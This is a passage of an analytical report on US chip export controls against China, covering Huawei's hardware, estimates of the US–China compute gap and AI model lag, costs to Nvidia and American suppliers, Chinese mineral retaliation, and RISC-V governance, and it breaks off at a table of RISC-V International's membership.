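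Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect 8,192 chips. Going by their speed on 4-bit numbers, they can do as much arithmetic as about 1,200 of Nvidia's B300s, or 17 of its racks. Every chip in Nvidia's rack has a fast connection to every other, but the SuperPoD's chips can't all communicate at full speed at once. Data for a distant chip has to pass through several layers of shared links, which can become congested. Engineers can reduce this congestion by keeping most communication between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the network measurements needed to judge how well the system works.

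### What the controls on machines achieved

The ban on EUV machines has had the clearest effect. Without them, SMIC makes chips about half as dense as TSMC's, which makes Huawei's chips slower and less efficient. The ban is easy to enforce because ASML is the only supplier and its machines are too large and complicated to smuggle in pieces. It predates the 2022 rules. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from shipping any EUV machine to China since 2019. Without the ban, China would probably still be behind TSMC, as Intel and Samsung have been even with EUV machines, but by less.

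Controls on less advanced machines have worked less well. Patel and colleagues point out that ASML is still allowed to sell China an immersion machine that can make 7-nanometre chips, even to some SMIC plants. When Washington adds a restriction, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to stockpile machines. They spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, so these controls have at most slowed its expansion.

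China is also replacing some foreign machines with its own. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese suppliers won 35 percent of the country's spending on chipmaking equipment in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. They had over 40 percent of the market for machines that etch wafers or coat them with thin films, but only 18 percent for lithography. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls lithography the hardest bottleneck to overcome.

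The ban on selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China has probably mattered more than the controls on the machines for making it. CXMT bought years' worth of machines in 2024 and, as of September 2025, could still get important ones from Japan. Patel and colleagues also found that some restricted machines were not essential, because CXMT could run older ones more slowly at little extra cost. The machine controls explain only part of the delay in making HBM, since inexperience and the high profits on ordinary memory also contributed.

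Huawei now plans to get around the lithography limit by stacking one layer of circuits on top of another, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching the Ascend line in 2030. Epoch AI found that US export controls do not cover most of the machines for bonding two layers together. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Stacking three or more layers would be harder, partly because the controls cover some of the machines that make the vertical connections between layers.

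## Have the controls slowed China's AI?

The controls have probably delayed China's AI models by a few months, but nobody has measured the effect. American data centres hold several times as much computing power as Chinese companies can use, yet the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by only about four to eight months. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) similarly rates the United States and its allies as dominant in chips and cloud computing, but rates their AI models as equal to China's.

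Even a severe shortage of chips can cause a fairly short delay, so the small gap in models doesn't prove that the large gap in computing power is unimportant, though critics of the controls often treat it as proof.

### The gap in computing power

Rhodium Group projects that in 2027 the computing power installed in the United States will be six times what Chinese firms can use, including rented chips, if those firms can rent only through the large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the projected lead doubles. The results for 2030 depend on how fast China's own chip production grows.

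| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These figures imply that American policy matters most if Chinese chipmaking goes badly. In that case, China would have about 6% as much computing power as the United States in 2030 under strict enforcement, and 20% if it could rent computing power. If Chinese chipmaking goes well, the figures are 20% and 33%. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between strict enforcement and allowing rental, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's technology advisers keep changing.

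Other estimates of the current lead are similar. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the analyst Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven times, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine. King projects that the chips China owns in 2026 will amount to less than 5 percent of the American total. That would be a lead of more than 20 times, but the projection leaves out rented chips.

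The gap in computing power between individual labs can be quite different from the gap between countries. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on why the gap in models has widened, cites an estimate that one American lab has more than 36 times the computing power of DeepSeek, which is much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance.

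Training a very large model also takes many chips in one place. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

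### How far behind are Chinese models?

Evaluators usually express the gap between American and Chinese models as a lag, which is how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind in April 2026. It combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models using a method adapted from educational testing, which places all the models on one scale of ability. An extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task, which would raise an even chance to 75 percent.

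CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls, so it isn't a neutral judge. But Epoch AI got a similar result with its own index. It found that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, and that every model at the frontier in that time was American.

Hacking ability matters most for security, and the UK's AI Security Institute has measured it separately. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute gave models 70 tests of narrow hacking skills. Two Chinese models performed about as well as closed American models that were 4 to 7 months older, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry later tested a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which was the best at hacking of the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download).

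| Evaluator | What it compared with leading American models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023, general ability | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |

All of these figures except Epoch AI's average describe particular models at particular times, and a single release can change how the two countries compare. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the race reset. K3 ranked third on a widely used index of general ability and first in a contest in which people compare web pages coded by models.

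Kimi K3 did much worse on some harder tests. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 solved about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. When CAISI and its British counterpart had models attack a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, guessed in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was about six months behind overall.

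Since then the gap seems to have widened. Huxiu reports that by 8 December no Chinese models were left in the top ten of Artificial Analysis's index, on which K3 had come third. The best of them, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap was only 4 points in January, but that comparison is less telling because Artificial Analysis has since changed its index to give more weight to unpublished questions and long tasks. More recently, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the top American score rose by 7 points and the top Chinese score by 1.

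In April 2026, CAISI found a lag of about 8 months, while Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference at 2.7 percent. Both can be right, because a gap in points can't simply be converted into months. As models approach the maximum score on a test, several months of progress may add only a point or two.

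### Why a big shortage can cause a short lag

Chinese labs don't have to match American computing power to reach the level that American models have today. They only have to reach it later, when they have more chips and better algorithms have reduced the number of chips needed. If both countries progress at the same rate and use the same algorithms, the lag is:

lag in years = log(R) ÷ log(g)

R is the leader's computing power divided by the follower's, and g is the factor by which a lab's effective computing power grows each year, counting both more chips and better algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that labs triple their computing power every year and that better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result to a third. Then g is 9. If the leader has six times as much computing power as China, China will be about 10 months behind. Halving China's computing power would raise R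 to 12 and the lag to about 14 months, an increase of only four months.

The formula also shows that the follower can fall further behind even if the lag in months stays the same. If progress were twice as fast, the same sixfold shortage would cause a lag of only 5 months, but those 5 months would contain as much progress as 10 did before. Mowshowitz similarly wrote of K3 that the lag was shorter than before but "the months are denser now".

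The real lag could be longer than the formula implies if labs keep their best algorithms secret, or if more computing power helps the leader discover them faster. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much computing power makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't split all their work into parts that run at once. A lead could therefore grow over time. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent, so this effect may be getting stronger.

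Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, can offset some of the controls' effect because it saves computing power. The American lab has already done the trial and error needed to reach a good answer. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which found that Chinese organisations are distilling American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. Distillation may also explain K3's uneven results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a reason for the model's weakness at hacking. K3 produced no full exploits in tests where the leading American models succeeded in 20 of 41 tasks.

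If Chinese labs get much of their ability by copying American ones, how far they lag depends partly on what American labs release. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish abilities that China develops with its own chips, data and researchers from those it derives from the United States. They argue that Americans should ask how the gap would change if American labs slowed down. Chinese labs would slow down too if they depend on copying, but would catch up if they make their own discoveries.

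Finally, old chips stay useful for years. IFP found that developers kept training leading models on earlier generations for roughly four years. Of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025, 18 still relied mainly on the H100's generation. Chinese companies legally bought the H800, a chip of that generation, until October 2023. So for most of the time since the controls began, they have had chips about as good as those in many American clusters, though fewer of them. The H800s will be four years old in 2027, so the controls on newer chips should have more effect from about now.

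### DeepSeek and the H800

The argument over whether chips matter became public in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The model performed nearly as well as o1, then OpenAI's best public model for step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, which it had trained on H800s. In its paper on V3, the company estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. That figure left out earlier experiments, but many people took it as the cost of the whole model.

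Like many sceptical pieces, The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* claims that DeepSeek did this without the restricted chips. This is misleading, because DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia designed to avoid the 2022 rule. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed, but it is little evidence about the 2023 rule, which covered the H800.

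Supporters of the controls drew the opposite lesson. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that month that V3 was about as good as American models 7 to 10 months older, and that its low cost was roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs. On this view, cheaper training makes chips more valuable, because a lab with more of them can use the same savings to train a better model. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and has an interest in the controls, but his account has held up fairly well. Over a year later, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro lagged American models by an amount within the same range.

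DeepSeek's rise cast more doubt on another American assumption, that the United States could stop rivals from free-riding on models that cost billions of dollars to develop. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) set out to test this belief, among others. Chip controls do little to prevent such free-riding.

### Tencent and the H20

A few months before R1, Gupta, Walker and Reddie called hardware controls futile in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024). Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on H20s, the weaker chips that Nvidia could still sell to China. The researchers checked this against Tencent's published code, which used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that requires the A100's generation or later, and a way of sharing memory that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. These features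 fit the H20 and the H100 equally well, so the only evidence for the H20 specifically is Tencent's statement.

The paper explains how Tencent could manage with weaker chips. Hunyuan-Large is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each word and so needs less arithmetic. Tencent also trained it partly with 16-bit numbers, which chips process faster than 32-bit ones, and split the model across many chips. It also helped that the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the usual 80 for an H100.

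But the paper understates the handicap. It puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, while the H20's TPP is only 15 percent as high, so it would take almost seven H20s to match one H100's arithmetic. The paper also compares Hunyuan-Large mainly with other open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, rather than with the best closed ones. And American labs can use all these techniques on better chips.

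Gupta and colleagues also described how Chinese companies stockpiled, smuggled and rented restricted chips, and later evidence shows that all three were important. There is less support for their claim that better software makes up for weak hardware. Alibaba and ByteDance went on to train their best models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. After K3 came out, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that American officials were mapping how Chinese labs rent such chips. If software had made good chips unnecessary, these companies would probably not have gone to so much trouble to get them.

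### What Chinese developers say

Several Chinese developers have complained of shortages. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote an enormous amount to research.

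The shortages have also affected products. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for its developer service for several weeks in February 2025 because it lacked server capacity. That August, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next major model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, limited sales of its coding subscription in January 2026.

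Rationing alone is weak evidence that the controls have slowed China's AI, because American companies do it too. Anthropic introduced weekly limits for heavy users in 2025, though no export control applied to it. Executives may also prefer to blame Washington for a disappointing product. Tencent's spending is better evidence. The company told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because it couldn't get enough AI chips.

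A chip shortage in China does less to stop Chinese models from spreading abroad. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that these models run on American chips and cloud services. Any company with a data centre can download an open-weight model from DeepSeek or Moonshot and run it for customers without using any of the Chinese lab's computing power. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Beijing's priorities and constraints on the industry have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress as well.

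### What would have happened without the controls?

Measuring how much the controls have slowed China requires knowing how good its models would be without them. Comparing the lag before and after the controls doesn't help much, because Epoch AI's data starts in 2023, when the first rules were already in force, and the race to build chatbots began only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

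It is also hard to say how much of the gap in computing power the controls caused. American companies have more capital, so they would probably have bought more chips anyway. Beijing is now causing some of the shortage itself. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for its approval have the same TPP as 600,000 H100s, which is over half the TPP of all the chips Chinese companies are likely to produce this year. Without the controls, Beijing might have been less keen to keep foreign chips out.

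Even a large effect could be hard to detect. In the invented example above, China would be 6 months behind if America had three times its computing power, and 10 months behind if America had six times as much. Controls that halved China's computing power would therefore add 4 months to the lag, which is about how much the evaluators' estimates differ. A 7-month lag is consistent with controls that worked well or did almost nothing.

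The answer also depends on what the controls were for. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes them as half of a strategy to widen the gap in computing power, with American investment in chips and data centres as the other half. By that standard they are working, since China would surely have more chips if it could buy them freely. Whether they have made Americans safer depends on what the models can do, and there is much less evidence about that.

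The next two years should provide a better test. The remote-access rule starts to apply to existing data centres in February 2027, and Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to double the American lead in computing power that year. If chips matter as much as supporters of the controls believe, China's lag in AI should grow by several months, and labs that trained their models on rented chips should suffer most. Chinese labs should also fall further behind on abilities that take a lot of computing power to develop and are hard to copy. If the American lead in computing power doubles and China's lag hasn't changed by the end of 2028, the critics will have a much stronger case.

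American labs are trying to stop distillation at the same time, which could also make the lag grow. Prices would help to separate the two causes. A chip shortage should raise what Chinese companies pay for smuggled and rented chips, while a crackdown on distillation would either not affect those prices or raise demand for chips slowly, as labs replaced copied data with their own experiments. The size of the smuggling trade already suggests that Chinese buyers consider restricted chips worth the expense and risk.

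## What have the controls cost, and did they speed up China's self-reliance?

The controls have cost Nvidia about $15 billion in lost sales and unusable stock, and have hurt many smaller American suppliers. They also gave Beijing a reason to restrict minerals that American industry needs. China wanted to make its own chips long before 2022, but the controls made that goal more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers they had struggled to win. Because the controls also cut those chipmakers off from the best foundries and machines, China's progress has not kept up with its increased effort.

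### Nvidia and the toolmakers

Nvidia's biggest losses from the controls came in 2025. It took a $4.5 billion charge for the H20 and also estimated that the licence requirement cost it about $10.5 billion in sales over two quarters. China had brought in $17 billion the year before, or 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

Demand elsewhere has since far outweighed these losses. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. *The Nvidia way*, an article written after President Trump approved the H200 for China, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the approval could bring in $10 billion to $15 billion a year. That would be only 2 to 3 percent of Nvidia's revenue at its current annual rate. The company forecasts $130 billion in revenue for this quarter, assuming no sales of AI chips to Chinese data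 centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Even these figures probably overstate the loss. Memory and packaging are scarce, so Nvidia can usually take the supply it would have used for Chinese orders and make chips for other customers. The H20 was an exception, because Nvidia had designed it for China and few other customers wanted it. Lost Chinese sales will hurt Nvidia more if demand elsewhere weakens.

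The controls at first brought more business to the companies that make chipmaking machines. Lam Research warned in October 2022 that the new rules would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. But Chinese plants rushed to buy the older machines they could still get, and China's share of Lam's revenue rose from 31 percent in the year to June 2022 to 42 percent two years later. China also accounted for over a third of ASML's sales in 2024. The toolmakers therefore have more sales to lose now that Chinese plants are switching to local suppliers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese companies.

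The remote-access rule has spread the costs to Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Super Micro have told customers there they can't ship servers already on order, and that banks have paused loans for related data centres.

Some companies respond to controls by removing American parts from their products. After the United States tightened its rules on satellite exports in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales sold satellites without American components, partly so that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2023 that his company had replaced 13,000 parts and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards in three years. Makers of chip equipment find this harder, because nearly all chips are made with American technology, and the foreign direct product rule can cover a machine made abroad if it contains such a chip.

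### The effect on American suppliers

The most careful measurement of these costs is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. For share prices, the study used 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, affecting 156 suppliers. For revenue and jobs, it compared suppliers, from three years before a listing to three years after, with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer.

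| Outcome for the supplier | Change after a customer's listing |
|---|---|
| Share price, within 20 days | 2.5 percent lower than expected |
| Revenue | 8.6 percent lower |
| Employees | 6.6 percent fewer |
| Operating profit | lower by a quarter of its average |
| Capital investment | no significant change |
| New Chinese customers | 60 to 68 percent fewer |

The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared those companies would resell to listed ones or end up on a list themselves. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for this. Banks gave the suppliers smaller loans and charged them more.

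The paper's best-known figure is a $130 billion loss in stock market value, which is the average loss of $857 million per supplier multiplied by the number of suppliers. The 95 percent range for the fall in share prices, measured from ten days before an announcement to two days after it, was 1.5 to 3.8 percent, which would put the total between about $80 billion and $200 billion. The figure also reflects investors' expectations, which may have been wrong.

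For their revenue and jobs results, Crosignani and colleagues counted a supplier as affected only if the listing had noticeably hurt its share price. This excluded 17 of the 156 cases and may have made the average damage look larger. They found similar but less precise effects when they included those cases. The study covers restrictions on named Chinese companies, so it doesn't measure what the limits on chip speed have cost.

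It also found that the Chinese companies on the lists lost American suppliers but gained enough Chinese ones to keep their total about the same. Suppliers in other countries gained revenue, especially in countries allied with the United States. ASML, for example, sold machines to China for years before the Dutch government restricted the sales. Some allied companies therefore profited from the controls until their governments joined in.

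Three of the same researchers, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that mutual funds holding shares in the affected suppliers had lower and more volatile returns, and that the funds' managers responded by selling shares in exporters to China.

### Research and innovation

Critics of the controls worry most about lost research funding, because chip companies pay for research out of sales. Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2020 that a complete ban on sales to China would cost American chip companies 37 percent of their revenue. In 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated that a full break with China would cut American chip companies' research spending by about a quarter. Both estimates assume a complete break, which hasn't happened.

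Nvidia has shown no sign so far of cutting research. Its operating expenses, most of which go to research and development, were 57 percent higher in its latest quarter than a year earlier. The increase mostly reflects the AI boom, so it doesn't show that the controls were harmless. Smaller suppliers that didn't benefit from the boom could have cut their research unnoticed. The New York Fed study found that affected companies kept up their capital investment, but it didn't report research spending.

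Crosignani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Jiang and Mei that used patents to measure how much the United States and China depend on each other's technology. It found that US export controls unintentionally encouraged Chinese innovation that relies less on American technology. But more patents would not necessarily mean better chips, since a company that has lost its foreign supplier may spend years inventing its own version of something it could once buy.

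### Retaliation

China's most effective retaliation has been to restrict minerals. In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to that month's chip controls. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), so American buyers had few alternatives.

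Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, have given Beijing even more leverage. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China introduced export controls on some of them in April 2025 and greatly expanded the controls that October. China imposed the April controls in response to American tariffs, but the October expansion came ten days after BIS issued its rule on companies owned by listed ones. A month later, as part of a wider truce, the two governments suspended the October expansion and the BIS rule, and the suspensions now run until 10 January 2027.

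The July 2025 deal over chip design software and rare earth magnets had been similar. Both times, the United States gave up a control it had justified on security grounds. This may be the most serious harm from the controls so far, because the threat of losing minerals now limits which new controls Washington can risk imposing.

Some of China's recent trade measures respond to American actions other than chip controls. Kok (2026), in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*, attributes China's June export restrictions on ten American companies to a Pentagon blacklist. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) describes how China tightened controls on drone exports in August in response to American restrictions on Chinese telecommunications equipment, routers and robots, among other things.

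China has so far responded to the remote-access rule mainly with words. Its Foreign Ministry accused the United States of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures only if Washington went ahead, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, Beijing extended its pause on the gallium ban several days before it was due to expire, though it could have retaliated by letting the pause run out.

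The Straits Times suggests that Xi Jinping wants calm relations with Washington before a leadership congress in 2027 and hopes to settle disputes with Trump in person. Beijing may also be waiting to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule. The Institute for Progress had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, so strict enforcement would hurt the country. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told the newspaper that China keeps "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure goes further.

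### Beijing's limits on American chips

China has kept out chips that the United States was willing to sell. After Trump approved sales of the H200 in December 2025, two Chinese ministries called in Alibaba and other large companies to ask how many they wanted. Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* reports that one of Beijing's conditions was that purchases not undermine self-sufficiency.

In January 2026 Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and other officials told technology companies not to buy them unless absolutely necessary. Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026), which relays reporting from Reuters, adds that Beijing was considering exemptions for university research. Brookings notes that Chinese companies had bought no H200s by mid-May. They have received some since, but the pile of H200s in Hong Kong suggests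 that Beijing is still restricting the chips heavily.

The two governments' conditions also conflicted. According to AI Central, a newsletter, Washington required the H200s to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. The newsletter also reports that Shanghai and other cities had begun requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese makers.

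Beijing may have motives other than self-reliance. Chinese officials have said they suspect Nvidia's chips contain back doors, and delaying purchases could help them bargain for better chips. But it is hard to explain the rules for state-owned data centres as a bargaining tactic.

### Did the controls create the drive for self-reliance?

China set out to make its own chips well before 2022. In 2014 it launched a national investment fund of about $22 billion for the industry. Plans published the following year under the Made in China 2025 programme aimed to meet 70 percent of China's demand for chips by 2025. These efforts fell far short. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, supplied about 16 percent of the Chinese market in 2020.

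American controls are also older than the 2022 rule. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest. The National University of Defense Technology designed a replacement chip itself. The ban delayed the upgrade by roughly two years, to about 2018, but gave China's chip designers a project they would not otherwise have had. The United States then cut off the telecommunications company ZTE for several months in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. China's later spending was partly a reaction to these measures, so the fact that it started before 2022 doesn't prove that the controls had no influence on it.

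Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Spending partly supports this. The third round of the national chip fund, in 2024, was worth about $47 billion, slightly more than the first two combined. But the second round, which came before the controls, was already much larger than the first, and the AI boom would have given Beijing a reason to spend more anyway.

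The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than that of their government. Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had strongly preferred Nvidia, partly because of its CUDA software. Beijing could urge them to buy Chinese chips, but they had little commercial reason to do so while better ones were available. Once Washington restricted those better chips, companies had to consider Huawei or Cambricon. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than forty times that of a year earlier. The New York Fed study found the same effect on a larger scale, with listed companies turning to Chinese suppliers more than comparable unlisted ones did.

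Besides providing revenue, the customers that US controls push toward Chinese chipmakers report faults and write software for the chips, which makes the chips easier for the next customer to use. Beijing's own restrictions now push customers the same way, so Chinese chipmakers would keep many of them even if Washington lifted the controls.

But a Chinese chipmaker also needs a foundry, and here the controls did a lot of damage. In late 2020 Huawei introduced a phone chip that TSMC had made on its 5-nanometre process, the same generation Apple was using. TSMC then had to stop making Huawei's chips. Six years later, SMIC's best process still fits fewer transistors into a square millimetre than TSMC's 5-nanometre process did. Huawei is far more self-reliant than it was in 2020, but it has worse manufacturing technology. Cambricon also lost access to TSMC after BIS put it on the Entity List in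 December 2022.

The Cipher Brief argues that the controls promoted China's self-reliance but concedes that they "undoubtedly bought time", and both can be true. Sceptics often treat China's greater effort as proof that the controls backfired. If that effort eventually produces machines as good as ASML's, the controls will have brought forward the day when China no longer needs foreign suppliers. For now, Chinese companies make a larger share of China's chips, but those chips are worse than the ones Chinese designers could have ordered from Taiwan.

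### Do sales of weaker chips slow Chinese rivals?

The case for selling chips such as the H20 to China depends partly on whether they take customers from Huawei. In *NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China AI Chip Self sufficiency Plan*, Counterpoint Research expects Nvidia to win back 10 to 25 percent of the Chinese market with the H200 if Beijing allows the chip. Counterpoint thinks Chinese companies would train models on Nvidia's chips and run them on Chinese chips, which would leave Huawei plenty of business.

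Huawei's shipments don't suggest that competition from Nvidia has held the company back. They grew by roughly 60 percent in 2025, when Nvidia could sell the H20 for part of the year. In the first half of 2026, while Beijing was blocking most H200s, they grew at an annual rate of only about 40 percent. The comparison is rough because the figures for 2024 and 2025 come from different researchers and companies often ship more in the second half of the year. Still, it fits the evidence that memory and manufacturing limit Huawei more than demand does.

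Access to American chips could still slow the development of Huawei's software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after it failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, and Huawei presumably lost some of the feedback it needed to fix the problems. If no American chips had been available, DeepSeek's engineers would have had to keep working with Huawei's. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, which would take years to show up in sales.

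Beijing restricts large purchases of American chips, evidently because it thinks they would harm its own chipmakers. This supports the idea that sales could slow Chinese rivals, but it also means that Washington can't count on those sales. Beijing can let in American chips while Chinese ones are scarce and block them once local companies can fill the orders. In that case, Chinese labs would get more computing power and Huawei would lose few customers.

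## What is RISC-V, and why do some lawmakers want to restrict it?

China's drive for self-reliance extends to the instruction set, the list of commands that software can give a processor. Chinese companies have mostly used instruction sets that belong to Arm or Intel, and governments can stop those firms from licensing their technology to China. RISC-V (pronounced "risk five") is a free instruction set, and nobody can revoke the right to use it. Since 2023, members of Congress from both parties have asked the Commerce Department to restrict how American companies work with Chinese companies on RISC-V. The department has reviewed the question but announced no such restriction.

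### From Berkeley to Switzerland

Krste Asanović, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, started RISC-V in May 2010 with two graduate students, Yunsup Lee and Andrew Waterman. RISC stands for "reduced instruction set computer", an approach that gives a processor a small number of simple commands. RISC-V was the university's fifth major RISC instruction set. RISC-V International, a non-profit, now manages the standard.

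RISC-V has a base of about 40 commands and optional extensions for tasks such as multiplication or working on long rows of numbers at once. Companies can also add private commands. A program that uses only the base and the common extensions should run on any processor that supports them, whoever made it.

Little in RISC-V was new. RISC-V International points out that the ideas behind the design go back at least 40 years and that the Berkeley projects filed no patents on it. Companies value RISC-V mainly because it is a shared standard, like USB, so they can all use the same software.

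The Pentagon paid for only part of RISC-V's development. The Berkeley laboratory where it began received $10 million over five years from Intel and Microsoft, which were interested in parallel computing and had not asked for an instruction set. RISC-V International says that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did not fund the original instruction set but did fund some of the early processors and played a significant part in later development. RISC-V International's *History* in the official manual makes less of a distinction, listing two DARPA programmes among the sponsors that partly funded "the RISC-V architecture and implementations". Berkeley published the results for anyone to use, as universities normally do with basic research.

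In 2015, 36 organisations founded the RISC-V Foundation, a non-profit incorporated in Delaware, to look after the standard. By November 2019 it had more than 325 members, including Huawei, which the United States had put on the Entity List in May. In November, the foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, announced that it would move to Switzerland. According to the South China Morning Post's *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*, she said members around the world had said they would be "a lot more comfortable" if it were not an American organisation. The board, including its American directors, voted unanimously for the move. The new body, RISC-V International, was formed in March 2020.

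RISC-V International says it moved to Switzerland to reduce uncertainty for its members, and that it wasn't escaping US restrictions because none applied to RISC-V. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* says the organisation left to avoid possible breaches of US sanctions on Huawei and other Chinese members. These accounts differ mostly in tone. Members were worried about future US restrictions, and the move made it harder for Washington to impose them.

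### How members agree on a standard

RISC-V International had about 4,600 members in 70 countries in 2025, including companies, universities and individuals. The premier members have the most influence. Of the 24 that CSIS counted, 12 were Chinese, 9 were American, and one each came from Taiwan, Brazil and Spain. Che, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, found that half of the 20 premier members in May 2022 were also Chinese.

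Two groups make the decisions. The Technical Steering Committee oversees the engineering work, and the board gives final approval. Chinese companies and institutes have fewer seats on both than their share of premier members would suggest:

| Group | Total | From mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Premier members, 2025 | 24 | 12 |
| Technical Steering Committee, November 2026 | 22 | 9 |
| Board of Directors, November 2026 | 22 | 6 |

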